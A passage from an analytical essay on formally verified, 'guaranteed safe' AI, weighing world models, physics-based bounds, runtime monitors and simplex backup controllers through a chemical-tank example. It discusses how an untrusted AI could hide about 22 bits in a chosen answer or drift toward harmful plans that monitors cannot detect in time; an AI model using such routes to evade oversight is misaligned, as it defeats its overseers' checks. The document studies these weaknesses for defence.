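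One of their tests, the "trap bandit", closely resembles the tank with its hidden bit. The agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one that pays off 70% of the time and one that pays off 30% of the time, and has to learn which is which. In a safe world, that is the whole task. In a risky world, the better-paying option also carries some chance of losing 1,000 points. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and judges each option by the worse of the two worlds. Regret is the shortfall against a player who knows the true world.

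| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The agent's set of possible worlds protects it from a badly wrong guess, but in a mostly safe world this protection multiplies its regret by about a hundred. The experiment is weaker as an answer to the objection, because the designers put risky worlds in the set. If the set had contained only safe worlds, the agent would have chosen the trapped option, just as the overconfident Bayesian did. The experiment also has no verifier or untrusted AI, and the cautious party is the agent itself.

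*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) comes closer to a proof about an untrusted system, using a seven-by-seven grid world. The nine middle cells are unsafe, and 16% of moves slip. Without intervention, the worst controller enters the unsafe block almost every time. The method uses logs of 12,000 episodes to build a shield that forbids certain actions, then certifies that the chance of entering the block within 16 steps is at most 7.4%. The true chance was 0.8%, and the certified limit held in all 100 datasets tested.

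The guarantee is sound and useful, even though its bound is nine times the true risk. It shows that caution about unknown probabilities need not make a guarantee vacuous. But this world consists entirely of its cells, with no chemistry beneath them that the model could leave out.

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* partly answers the request for a milder kind of optimization. It applies the same mathematics to goals, and judges a plan by the lowest score that any function in a convex set of scoring functions gives it. A *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top few per cent of ordinary plans instead of taking the very best, fits this scheme. Its set contains every scoring function that stays close to the stated goal on average over ordinary plans. For any one rare plan, some function in the set can give it a terrible score, so it is safer to spread the choice over many plans.

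In the earlier example of a million approved plans, the 100 that score best cause harm. A full optimizer almost surely picks one of them. A quantilizer that draws at random from the best 1% chooses among 10,000 plans, so its risk is 1%. This method requires knowing that harmful plans are rare among ordinary plans, but not how they do their damage. However, it gives up most of the benefit of searching, and a 1% risk is still far too high for a tank.

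Computing time is also a concern for larger problems. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proved limits on the regret of learners that use such sets, including in simple kinds of reinforcement learning, but did not address how long the learners would take to run. Kosoy and Pathak found a fast learner for one case, in which the constraints are linear and the possible actions and outcomes each fill a ball. If the outcomes instead fill a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions), the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no fast method exists for all cases unless P = NP. Choosing the best action is then hard even when the true hypothesis is known.

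These results concern whole families of problems, and an engineer who can choose the model may be able to stay within an easy family. But the results do show that we can't assume a good general-purpose algorithm exists.

### Ammann's defence

In a 2025 reply to critics, Ammann likewise wants models to be accurate, in the sense of being sound, but does not require them to be exact. They would give probabilities for some variables and stay agnostic about others. Such a model does not need complete data on the starting conditions, which answers part of Dickson's complaint that nobody can measure them. The tank proof at half feed, for example, works without any measurement of the contaminant.

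Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play in a simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to simulate, so the engineers replaced it with three extra springs. The robot went on to beat most human players. This shows that a crude substitute for a fine level can be good enough for a task, but not that the substitute is sound. Ammann concedes that nobody has certified a limit on its error, and would rely on runtime monitoring to catch differences between the model and reality. An uncertified model is acceptable for a robot that only loses a point when the model is wrong, but not for a chemical plant.

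Viruses are a better illustration. Predicting how ill a virus will make someone would take an impossible amount of data. But Ammann argues that to guarantee it can't infect people, it is enough to check whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, and to reject it if one might. Because this test is an overapproximation, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It is sound only if biologists are right about how infection starts, and it covers only infection of people, so a virus that attacked crops would pass.

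### Refusing whatever the model cannot rule out

Software raises the same problem more sharply. In an online discussion of davidad's plan, a commenter asked whether the world model would have to contain every "zero-day", a flaw that defenders do not yet know about. If so, the plan is hopeless. Another commenter proposed rejecting an action, and penalising it in training, whenever the model can't rule out with high confidence that the action exploits such a flaw. Training would then favour simple actions that are easy to verify.

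The designers then have to show only that a particular request is very unlikely to trigger an unknown flaw, not that the whole program is free of them. They may be able to show this for an ordinary request that the server has handled a million times, even if the server is full of flaws. For the tank, the rule would be to refuse any supplier whose material the laboratory has not tested under the conditions of use, so the AI that prefers the faster batches would have to wait for a test. The commenter who had asked about zero-days accepted that actions are easier to check than whole programs, but doubted that any such method would soon be competitive.

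The rule works only if the model represents its own uncertainty. A model in which heat depends on temperature alone can imply with certainty that a new supplier will not matter. That conclusion is wrong, but the rule cannot detect the error. To avoid this, designers have to make the model treat anything outside a list of tested conditions as possibly dangerous by default.

That is an improvement, but the designers must still decide what counts as the same condition. The laboratory may have tested two products separately, and the AI may then schedule one straight after the other in the same tank, so that residue from the first contaminates the second. Both batches are on the list, so the schedule would be allowed unless the designers had realised that sequence matters. If they approve only exact repeats of past operations to be safe, the AI can do little that the plant was not already doing.

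### Who knows how wide to make the bound?

Some critics think that a model loose enough to be sound will always be too loose to be useful. One of Ammann's commenters asked for a sketch of a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and nobody in the discussion supplied one. It is hard to see how anyone could, since a model that allows every response a person might have to a message also allows the disastrous ones, so every message would fail verification. Ammann in effect grants this case in the 2025 reply, saying that the approach does not suit chatbots and recommending it for fields that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics.

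That criticism is too strong in those fields, because the grid's certificate and the proof for the tank at half feed are not vacuous. The more serious difficulty is that both depend on somebody having known what to allow for.

The formal condition compares the model with f, the real dynamics, from every fine state, so checking it requires a description of the fine states and what they do. In the tank example that was easy, because the example stipulated that contamination exactly doubles the heat. If a contaminant sped up the reaction fivefold instead, the reaction would release 100 kilowatts at half feed against the jacket's 60, and the "sound" model would fail. One could check the model against a detailed theory of chemistry, but that theory needs a list of what might be in the tank. So someone must already know what the missing level could do in order to bound it, and if that knowledge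 comes from a finer model, the same question arises about the finer model.

Credal sets have this problem too. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) states the usual assumption that the true distribution lies somewhere in the set, although nobody knows where. Kosoy and Pathak's learner likewise requires one of its hypotheses to be true, though each hypothesis only partly describes the world. These assumptions are much weaker than assuming that the exact probabilities are known, but no proof inside the model can confirm them.

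Measurement can stop the regress, within limits. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) estimates ranges for the unknown probabilities from recorded runs of a system that steers by camera. It then proves that, with a chosen level of confidence that the data were representative, the system is safe with at least a stated probability. The theorem applies only to the environment that produced the data. Ranges estimated from a year of clean batches would be narrow and well supported, but they would be wrong once the supplier changed, and the AI that chooses the supplier can make that change.

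Designers can also look for a bound that requires less knowledge of the missing level. Suppose a full feed holds enough chemical energy to warm the tank by 200 degrees, and the vessel is safe up to 120 °C. A tenth of the feed can then warm it by at most 20 degrees, so a tank that starts at 80 °C ends no higher than 100 °C, even if all of that smaller feed reacts at once and the coolant fails. The limit holds however much a contaminant speeds the reaction up, because a faster reaction doesn't release more energy in total. Using the smaller feed cuts the output per batch by nine-tenths, and the designers still have to know that no contaminant adds much energy of its own, makes a more energetic reaction possible or produces gas, but that is a much shorter list than everything that might speed the reaction up.

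## Second reply: known physics sets limits, and machines can be built in isolated layers

The energy limit on a small feed holds no matter how much a contaminant speeds up the reaction, because it rests mainly on a law of physics. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose basing a whole approach to AI safety on limits that no adversary can break. They would extend proof from software to "provably compliant hardware", such as a lock that opens only for the right key or a plane that won't fly into buildings. Secure hardware would check a proof or a signature before the device could act.

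In later comments on Dickson's essay, Omohundro described the aim more modestly, as infrastructure that a hostile AI cannot exploit. People often object that no method can verify every possible program. Omohundro replies that engineers only need to verify the systems they design, and can design them to be easy to verify. Similarly, engineers don't have to predict what every arrangement of matter will do if they can build machines from arrangements they understand.

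Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety against a strong adversary requires a proof. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, the axioms allow some situation in which it fails, and a capable adversary may find it. But that situation may never occur in reality, since a cautious model allows many that never do. The argument also works only if the axioms are true of the real machine, and the axioms of the two-variable tank model are not.

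### How much physicists know about everyday matter

Dickson had complained that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules. Omohundro replied that the fundamental rules are complete for this purpose, and cited the physicist Sean Carroll. Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that physicists know all the laws underlying everyday life, including those beneath biology, chemistry and technology. These laws make up the "core theory", which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity for weak gravity.

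Carroll's case depends on the core theory being an *effective field theory*. Such a theory describes what particles do below a chosen energy, the cutoff, and accounts for the influence of anything above it through correction terms. Most of these terms shrink as the energy falls further below the cutoff, so physicists can tell from the theory itself where it applies. They couldn't do this with Newton's law of gravity, which might have failed for strong gravity, weak gravity or high speeds, and only experiments could show which.

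Carroll sets the cutoff at 10¹¹ electronvolts (eV) per particle, because physicists have used accelerators to study individual particle collisions up to about that energy. Everyday processes involve far less energy per particle.

| Process or limit | Energy per particle |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 eV |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 eV |
| Binding of the electron in a hydrogen atom | 13.6 eV |
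| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 1.8 × 10⁷ eV |
| Carroll's generous limit for everyday life | 10⁹ eV |
| Cutoff of the core theory | 10¹¹ eV |

An undiscovered particle could still be important if it interacted strongly enough with ordinary matter. But any particle that affects electrons can also appear when electrons collide with their antiparticles, so experimenters can look for it. Their measurements rule out unknown particles below about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV that interact with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that about 10²¹ of them pass through a person in a lifetime and roughly one hits an atom. Heavier particles could exist, but Carroll calculates that they would be too rare to matter. Experiments also show that any new force acting over more than a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity.

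Carroll does not claim to have a theory of everything or a proof that the core theory is enough, and expects physicists to discover new particles. Carroll also calls it "ludicrous" to suppose that anyone has the correct theory of the higher levels, such as psychology or economics. The core theory rules out an unknown force that heats the tank, but it does not rule out an unknown substance in the tank.

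Some critics doubt even the claim about fundamental laws. The blog post *Physics of Everday Life* (2019) objects that leading minds in many eras would have said the same, including the ancient Greeks and the physicists after Newton. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics could lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". The cutoff answers both objections well, because a revision can change what happens above the cutoff without changing chemistry, as long as quantum mechanics, relativity and the principle that distant events do not affect each other still hold at low energies.

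One commenter on Dickson's essay offered to bet, at high odds, that some common experience depends on physics nobody yet understands, such as the interaction of gravity with quantum theory. The example is a poor one, because *Quantum General Relativity and Effective Field Theory* (Donoghue, 2022) explains that physicists already have a quantum theory of gravity that works at ordinary energies. The commenter also pointed out that cosmic rays can exceed Carroll's limit. Omohundro replied that most carry only 10⁶ to 10⁹ eV, and that an adversary would find it extremely difficult to produce the rare powerful ones. The most powerful accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, needs 27 kilometres of superconducting magnets.

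Omohundro therefore suggested that engineers could calculate the time and energy an AI would need to create conditions in which the core theory fails, and then restrict its access to them. For exotic physics, this would give engineers a known boundary around the region where the model holds, which the tank's designers lacked.

### A bound that needs no chemistry

Another commenter objected that nobody can calculate the behaviour of a complex system far into the future, even if its laws are known. Omohundro answered that simulation is not the only way to prove something about a system, and gave the example of a weight on a spring. Its equation is

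m · d²x/dt² = −kx

where m is the mass, x the distance from the rest position and k the stiffness of the spring. It follows that the total energy, ½mv² + ½kx², never changes, where v is the speed. If the total is E, then x can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and 1 joule of energy, the weight will never be more than 10 centimetres from rest. Nobody has to work out where it will be at any particular time.

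The same reasoning can apply to a device whose workings are unknown. Suppose a sealed device sits in an insulated bath that holds 10 kilograms of water at 20 °C. The device can release at most 1 megajoule, a little over a quarter of a kilowatt-hour, and nothing else heats the bath. Water needs about 4,190 joules per kilogram to warm by one degree, so once the heat has spread evenly,

T ≤ 20 + 1,000,000 / (10 × 4,190) ≈ 44 °C

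The limit is the same whether the device contains a battery, a fuel or a reaction that no chemist has seen, so an AI could not find an internal design that exceeds it, however many designs it searched.

The designers still need some knowledge to use this bound. Before the heat spreads, the device could boil a small part of the water, and 1 megajoule is enough to turn about 0.4 kilograms of it into steam. A specification that concerns pressure would have to allow for that. To justify the figure of 1 megajoule, the designers also have to know that the device cannot release nuclear energy and that its fuel holds no more energy than they think. Conservation of energy alone would give a useless guarantee, because by Einstein's formula E = mc², a single gram of any material contains 90 million megajoules.

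Suppose the bath is next to the chemical tank. The device sends a one-watt radio signal for one second, which uses 1 joule, a millionth of its stored energy. The tank's coolant valve happens to respond to the signal and closes. The reaction then overheats the tank with energy that was already in the tank. The proof about the bath is still correct, and the water is still below 44 °C.

The trace metal from the AI's chosen supplier caused harm in a similar way, by speeding up a reaction without supplying the energy for it. An energy limit restricts what a device can do with its own energy, but not what it can trigger. To limit what it can trigger, the designers would have to count every store of energy that the device can influence. For a radio transmitter in an industrial plant, that total would probably be too large to be useful. The alternative is to cut the connection, for example by shielding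 the device so no signal gets out.

### Machines built in layers

Omohundro's proposal relies on such isolation. Most engineering disciplines, Omohundro wrote, use a stack of models in which each layer is justified by the one below. In a computer chip, the physics of electric fields and solid materials supports a model of the physical layout, which in turn supports a model of the digital circuit. Manufacturers publish design rules for the layout. If a design follows them, the chip will do what the digital model predicts, and a programmer can forget about electric fields. (The isolation sometimes fails, as in the Rowhammer attack, where repeated access to some memory cells flips bits in others.)

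To turn this practice into proof, engineers need to know how errors pass from one layer to the next. Tegmark and Omohundro name this as a central challenge, and propose that researchers formalize the whole hierarchy of approximations that physicists use. A simple case shows what that involves. Suppose a model predicts the tank's temperature to within 2 degrees, each degree changes the pressure by at most 0.05 bar, and the formula for pressure is itself accurate to within 0.1 bar. The predicted pressure is then accurate to within

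0.05 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.2 bar

This works well while the tank is cool. But near 87 °C, where the reaction begins to produce heat faster than the jacket can remove it, an error of 2 degrees can determine whether the tank cools down or runs away. The predicted pressure a few minutes later could then be wrong by any amount. So engineers have to know where such points are and design the machine to stay away from them.

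### Does the freezing of water follow from the laws of particles?

The plan also assumes that physicists understand how each level follows from the one beneath it. Two commenters on Dickson's essay disagreed about this at length.

One of them, who had worked on molecular simulation, sided with Omohundro. Physicists know how quantum field theory reduces to quantum chemistry, and how that reduces to the mechanics of fluids and solids. Each step loses some accuracy, but they know what they are leaving out and why, and can check with a more accurate calculation. For example, they leave out the gravity between molecules when calculating the freezing point of water because it is far too weak to affect the result.

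The other commenter replied that these approximations are local. Physicists simplify in one way for optical fibres, in another for friction and in another for semiconductors, and have no general way to derive the higher levels from the lower ones. Often they just measure the higher level and fit a model to the results, which tends to be more accurate than deriving it from the lower one. Where engineers lack a good model of some effect, they overbuild the machine to suppress it. As a test, the commenter proposed asking an educated person who knows all of quantum field theory but has no experience of ice how water freezes under pressure. That person, the commenter argued, would have no idea that forms such as Ice VII exist. The commenter expects this gap to be "the death of anything like formal verification".

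The simulator answered by tracing the path from particles to water:

1. The weak nuclear force and gravity drop out, because their effects on freezing are negligible.
2. Quarks and gluons form atomic nuclei. Supercomputers can calculate the mass of a proton directly from the theory, but they can manage only about two protons or neutrons at once. An oxygen nucleus has 16, so physicists switch to an approximate theory of nuclei.
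3. What remains is nuclei, electrons and light, which obey quantum electrodynamics. Two very different ways of measuring the theory's basic constant agree to one part in 100 million.
4. Simulations that start from these laws, with no adjustable parameters, give properties of bulk materials that are compatible with experiment. (The simulator was not sure whether anyone had yet calculated the freezing point this way.)

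The last step is the most open to doubt, because researchers might adjust their approximations until they get the answer they expect. The simulator's evidence against this was that the most practical method for semiconductors consistently underestimated the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron to carry current. Everyone in the field knew this for decades, but as a whole they did not accept corrections that seemed designed only to fix the number. This is good evidence of honesty, but it also shows that researchers can know about an error for decades before they have a principled way to remove it.

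The two commenters disagreed more about physics than about proof. One claimed only that a perfect computer running the known laws would get the right freezing point, and "probably" agreed with the other's pessimism about formal verification. The evidence they exchanged supports that pessimism. To prove that a model is a sound abstraction, someone has to set a limit on the error of every approximation, in every state the machine might reach. Knowing that water obeys the laws of particles doesn't supply those limits. Measurement can supply some of them, but only for the conditions measured.

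### The cost of quantum chemistry

davidad would start the world model one step up from particle physics, on the grounds that "We only need to model quantum chemistry and higher levels". An explanation of the plan reports that davidad expected the whole project to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulation strongly objected to the word "only". Simulating how nuclei move in a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores, and a cubic centimetre contains 10²¹ such cubes. Simulations still cannot reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor.

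Nobody proposes to simulate a factory atom by atom, and another commenter described davidad's world model as "a very coarse projection of the world". That answers the practitioner's objection about the amount of calculation, but not the other objection. If an AI designed a tiny machine that depended on weak forces between molecules, which the usual approximations handle poorly, people would need a finer calculation to check the design. A coarse model cannot show by itself that those forces don't matter.

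The practitioner did not think this ruined the plan. The AI could propose experiments and predict their results, and people could run the experiments under tight security. Meanwhile, researchers could develop AI tools for faster quantum calculations. The practitioner argued that if such tools proved impossible, no AI could invent anything too strange for people to check. This assumes that an AI must make its discoveries by calculation, but the AI that chose the tank's supplier found the faster batches in the plant's records, without any chemistry.

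Another suggestion was to use a specialised AI system like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Such a system could make predictions easier and so help people find dangerous reactions they had overlooked. But a proof that rules out such reactions would also need a limit on how wrong the system's predictions can be.

### Physics in a proof assistant

Omohundro wants engineers to write their models in a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. When Omohundro joined the discussion of Dickson's essay in 2024, Lean's library already contained most of an undergraduate mathematics course, and a chemical physics group had begun to formalize its field. Omohundro expected AI to translate textbooks and engineering manuals into the same form. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and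 AI has since gone well beyond that level.

In Lean, the limit on the bath would be a theorem with explicit premises: the device releases at most 1 megajoule, nothing else heats the water, and the water needs at least a certain amount of heat per degree. If an engineer forgot to state that nothing else heats the water, the proof would fail. Such a gap is easy to miss in a textbook derivation. The program that checks the proof can also be short enough for people to inspect. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one of 300 lines.

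Better theorem proving does not show that the premises are true. In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, Omohundro (2024) offered to write an account of how physics, experiments and engineering models fit together. In response, Jobst Heitzig repeated the basic objection that a proof concerns only a model, and wrote that this left it unclear what the "guarantee" guarantees.

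Omohundro concedes that some premises of physics have not been proved. One is molecular chaos, the assumption that the velocities of two gas molecules are unrelated before they collide, which physicists use to derive the statistical behaviour of a gas from the motion of single molecules. Another concerns decoherence, the process by which quantum systems come to behave like ordinary objects with definite properties. Omohundro considers both premises extremely well supported by experiment but not yet formally justified in general, and would add them to the model as axioms. Cryptographers similarly assume that certain functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and many of their proofs would no longer establish security if that assumption were false.

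Omohundro calls this "risky in an adversarial context", because a powerful AI might control matter finely enough to violate the axioms, though Omohundro thinks that unlikely. It certainly does seem unlikely for a litre of gas, where the AI would have to coordinate the motion of about 10²² molecules. We have much less reason to be confident about a device made of a few thousand atoms. Omohundro would like a precise estimate of the probability that each such axiom is true, but doubts that the philosophical groundwork for one exists.

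## Third reply: restrict the system and watch for departures from the model

A powerful AI could violate Omohundro's axioms about gases only if it had equipment that controls matter finely enough. The third reply is therefore that designers can leave the physics incomplete if the system has too little reach to exploit the gaps, and if something takes control away from it when observations stop matching the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The AI may be highly capable, but its proposals affect the physical world only while certain conditions hold.

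### Narrow tasks and single answers

Ammann recommends guaranteed safe AI for jobs such as managing electrical grids and supply chains, with specifications that list the states the system must avoid. For the tank, the AI could be given the narrow job of setting the coolant valve, while people choose the suppliers and the order of the products. Contaminants could still get in, but the AI would no longer influence how often they do, so the plant's past records would be a fair guide to the future rate. The designers should also limit how fast the valve can move, because a valve that slams shut can send a pressure wave down the pipe, which the two-variable model leaves out.

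Restricting an AI this way may limit its usefulness, since one that only moves a valve may do little that a thermostat couldn't. One of Ammann's commenters asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used advanced AI only where they could formally verify its answers. Ammann hopes that many narrow applications, built with the same tools, would add up to wide coverage.

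Designers can also limit what an AI conveys through its answers. Suppose it plans the order in which the tank handles ten products. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, so an AI free to pick any of them could hide almost 22 bits of information in its choice. Ammann's rule is to accept an answer only if it comes with a proof that no other answer is correct, which would cut this to at most one bit. To give the problem a single correct answer, designers might ask for the order that needs the least cleaning, with ties broken alphabetically. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept a looser limit. A choice among eight acceptable orders, for example, carries three bits.

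Restricting the system protects against an AI that has purposes of its own, but not against a question whose correct answer is harmful. For example, an honest AI asked for the production order that needs the least cleaning might give one that leaves residue from one product in the tank, where it speeds up the next reaction.

### Short periods of authorization

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest authorizing an AI for a limited period. If the verifier has not approved it again by the end of that period, operations shut down or move to a safe mode. A plan for a short period is easier to verify, and the model's errors have less time to accumulate. In the earlier example, an error rate of 0.001 per step cut the guarantee to 37% over 1,000 steps, but it would still be 99% over ten steps.

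However, if each renewal merely repeats the proof in the same model, the figure returns to 37% after a hundred ten-step periods. Renewal makes the system safer only if it adds new evidence, such as a laboratory test of the tank's contents.

### Monitors, and why a guarantee would need one

A *runtime monitor* compares observations with the model's predictions while the system runs, and triggers a fallback when they differ. Suppose it takes 4 megajoules to warm the tank and its contents by one degree, about what a tonne of water needs. The model then predicts that a tank at 80 °C with full coolant flow will cool by 0.3 degrees a minute. If the thermometer shows the temperature rising, the model is wrong about this batch, and the monitor can trigger the fallback even if nobody knows why. This is an advantage over the first reply, which required somebody to know in advance how large an effect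 a contaminant could have.

The commenter who had asked Ammann for a demonstration project called monitoring an excellent idea but said it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, had already explained why engineers need both a proof and a monitor. The proof shows that every run of the model is safe, and the monitor checks that the real system is behaving like the model. Their method uses a further proof to derive the monitor from the verified model, so that the monitor checks every assumption that matters to safety. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that such a monitor checks the controller's commands and also checks the system against the whole model, including the physics.

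Suppose, using invented numbers, that the proof limits the risk of a burst to one in 10,000 when the model is right. The model is wrong for one batch in 100, and each of those batches bursts the tank unless the monitor catches it. Without a monitor, the total risk is about 1 in 100. With a monitor that catches 99% of the bad batches, it is about 2 in 10,000. Monitoring therefore reduces the risk about fiftyfold, but the commenter has a point about the word "guarantee". The 99% comes from experience, so the final figure is an engineering estimate.

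### A trusted controller in reserve

Shutting down is not always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody should disable the controller of a moving car, so such a system needs a trustworthy backup. The usual design is the *simplex* arrangement, which engineers first used to test new controllers safely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). An untrusted, high-performance controller normally runs the system, a simpler trusted controller stands by, and a monitor controls when to switch. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains, this lets engineers use advanced controllers years before they know how to verify them.

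The switch has to happen while recovery is still possible. Ammann favours a version that Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. A second controller proposes a plan that starts with that command and ends somewhere the system can safely stay, such as a car parked at the roadside.
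3. A decision module checks the whole plan in the model, under every disturbance the model allows.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

The system therefore always has a checked plan in reserve. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the decision module works correctly. In one simulation, neural networks steering 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle caused a collision when used alone, but the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart under this arrangement. Ammann finds the approach attractive because it only requires showing, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still recover, rather than proving the advanced controller safe over a long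 period.

Related methods have worked on a real aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports September 2024 tests on a modified F-16. The system blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the jet nears a limit. In 14 tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, the jet never crossed its altitude limits or the boundary of its airspace. The system used a crude model that treated the jet as a single point and ignored wind.

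The tests also revealed two gaps in the model. The jet exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the real machinery that moves its control surfaces is more complicated than the model of it. The model also had no equation for airspeed, and in some tests the jet lost speed rapidly without breaking any of the limits. Singletary and colleagues propose extra margins and further limits to fix these problems. Still, the tests are good evidence that a backup can hold off a hostile operator despite a simplified model, at least when the operator can attack only through the control stick.

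A backup can also depend on the assumption that has failed. The proof of Mehmood and colleagues requires an accurate model of the system. Fully opening the tank's coolant valve passes as a backup in the two-variable model, but it does not stop a contaminated batch at 80 °C from overheating. A better backup would drain the tank into a large basin of cold water, which works for a much wider range of reactions. The backup also determines how much freedom the AI can have. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that a simplex system can be only as permissive as the certified region from which its backup can recover.

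### Is there time to recover?

Even a good backup can come too late. It succeeds only if

detection time + recovery time < time from the first visible sign to irreversible harm

Detection time runs from the first sign in the readings until the monitor triggers, and recovery time runs from then until the system is safe. Suppose the tank is at 80 °C with full coolant flow, the vessel is safe up to 120 °C, and the monitor triggers when the temperature is 2 °C above the predicted temperature. Draining the tank takes five minutes. The heat balance then gives these times for the original contaminant, which doubles the speed of the reaction, and for a much stronger one.

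| Speed of the reaction | Detection | Recovery | Time to reach 120 °C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice normal | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 23 minutes | Safe, with 15 minutes to spare |
| 100 times normal | 2 seconds | 5 minutes | 14 seconds | The vessel fails |

A better thermometer would not help in the second case, so the plant would need a backup that works within about 12 seconds or a feed too small to overheat the tank.

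The monitor also has to trigger early enough for the response to work. The drain has to start by about 94 °C to finish in time. An alarm at 110 °C would be too late, because even in the slower case the tank gets from 110 °C to 120 °C in 51 seconds. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of a car that must stay at least a foot from other cars. If the monitor waits until the gap is one foot, a collision may already be inevitable, so it has to compare the gap with the car's stopping distance.

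They prove that a fallback preserves safety if it replaces a bad command before the command takes effect. For a physical departure from the model, their proof requires the fallback to start when the departure does, but a monitor can detect a departure only after it has begun. The proof also covers recovery only within the model, which the departure has shown to be wrong. So the time to spare has to cover both the delay in detection and whatever else the model leaves out.

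Ammann's table-tennis robot shows how demanding the condition can be. Ammann would have a monitor detect errors in the robot's uncertified model of the bat and hand control to a backup controller. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) reports that the best settings for that model differ between topspin and underspin. The real robot also tended to hit the ball too far, so its designers had to adjust its training.

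Contact with the bat remains the main source of error in a newer robot from Sony that competes with professionals. In *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis*, Conti, Yang and colleagues (2026) cut the median error in where the ball lands from 37 centimetres under a standard model to 15 centimetres. The cameras measure the ball 200 times a second, fast enough to reveal a bad shot almost at once. But by then the ball has left the bat, so no backup controller can correct the shot, and a monitor could only make the robot play the next one more cautiously.

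### What the sensors miss

In both tank examples, the thermometer shows the problem as soon as it begins. Suppose instead that the trace metal slowly corrodes the wall of the vessel. Temperature and pressure match the predictions for months, until the wall gives way at normal pressure. The first visible sign might be a leak a few seconds before the burst. The process was slow, but the time available for recovery is short because it counts only from the first sign that a sensor can register. (Something that grows from an undetectable amount poses the same problem.)

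Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some verified properties depend on hidden physical states that no monitor can check directly. Mitsch and Platzer infer hidden variables from how other variables change over time, but this works only if the hidden variable affects the measurements in some way. A gauge for the thickness of the wall would solve the corrosion problem, but somebody would have to think of corrosion to install one. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) also names missing variables as a source of uncertainty, and recommends checking during operation that the model still applies and that the backup is still feasible. The check on the model can still miss a variable that nobody measures.

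Extra monitors help less if they share a weakness with the controller. Yu warns that monitors and recovery systems may rely on the same sensors or clocks as the controller and fail with it. If the tank's controller and its monitor both read a thermometer that is stuck at 75 °C, neither will react to a runaway.

A monitor also changes which harmful plans an optimizer will favour. If an alarm stops production, plans that set it off score badly, so a system that learns from experience will move towards plans that keep the readings normal. Most of those plans are harmless, because running the tank properly is usually the easiest way to keep the readings normal. But any harmful plans that remain are ones the monitor cannot detect in time. An AI looking for such a plan might need to experiment first, and the experiments could reveal what it was doing.

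## Do approximations that survive accidents survive a search for failures?

Every coarse model of a machine is an approximation, but engineers have good reason to trust many of them. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade, according to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite. Modern bridges have *passive robustness*, which means they withstand accidents and noise not aimed at causing failure. *Adversarial robustness* means withstanding a search, hostile or not, for the conditions that cause failure.

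### Why approximations work

One reason is *separation of scales*. The molecules in the tank collide billions of times a second, while the temperature changes over minutes. The molecules settle into a new average state long before the temperature has moved much, so the model can ignore them. This works as long as nothing drives the fast process in time with its own motion. For example, a model of a tower's slow changes can ignore its swaying if gusts of wind arrive at random moments. Without friction, 10,000 gentle pushes in time with the swaying would move the tower about a hundred times as far as 10,000 at random moments.

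Another reason is *averaging over many parts*. The pressure on the tank wall comes from countless impacts, and the strong ones cancel out the weak ones as long as the impacts are independent or nearly so.

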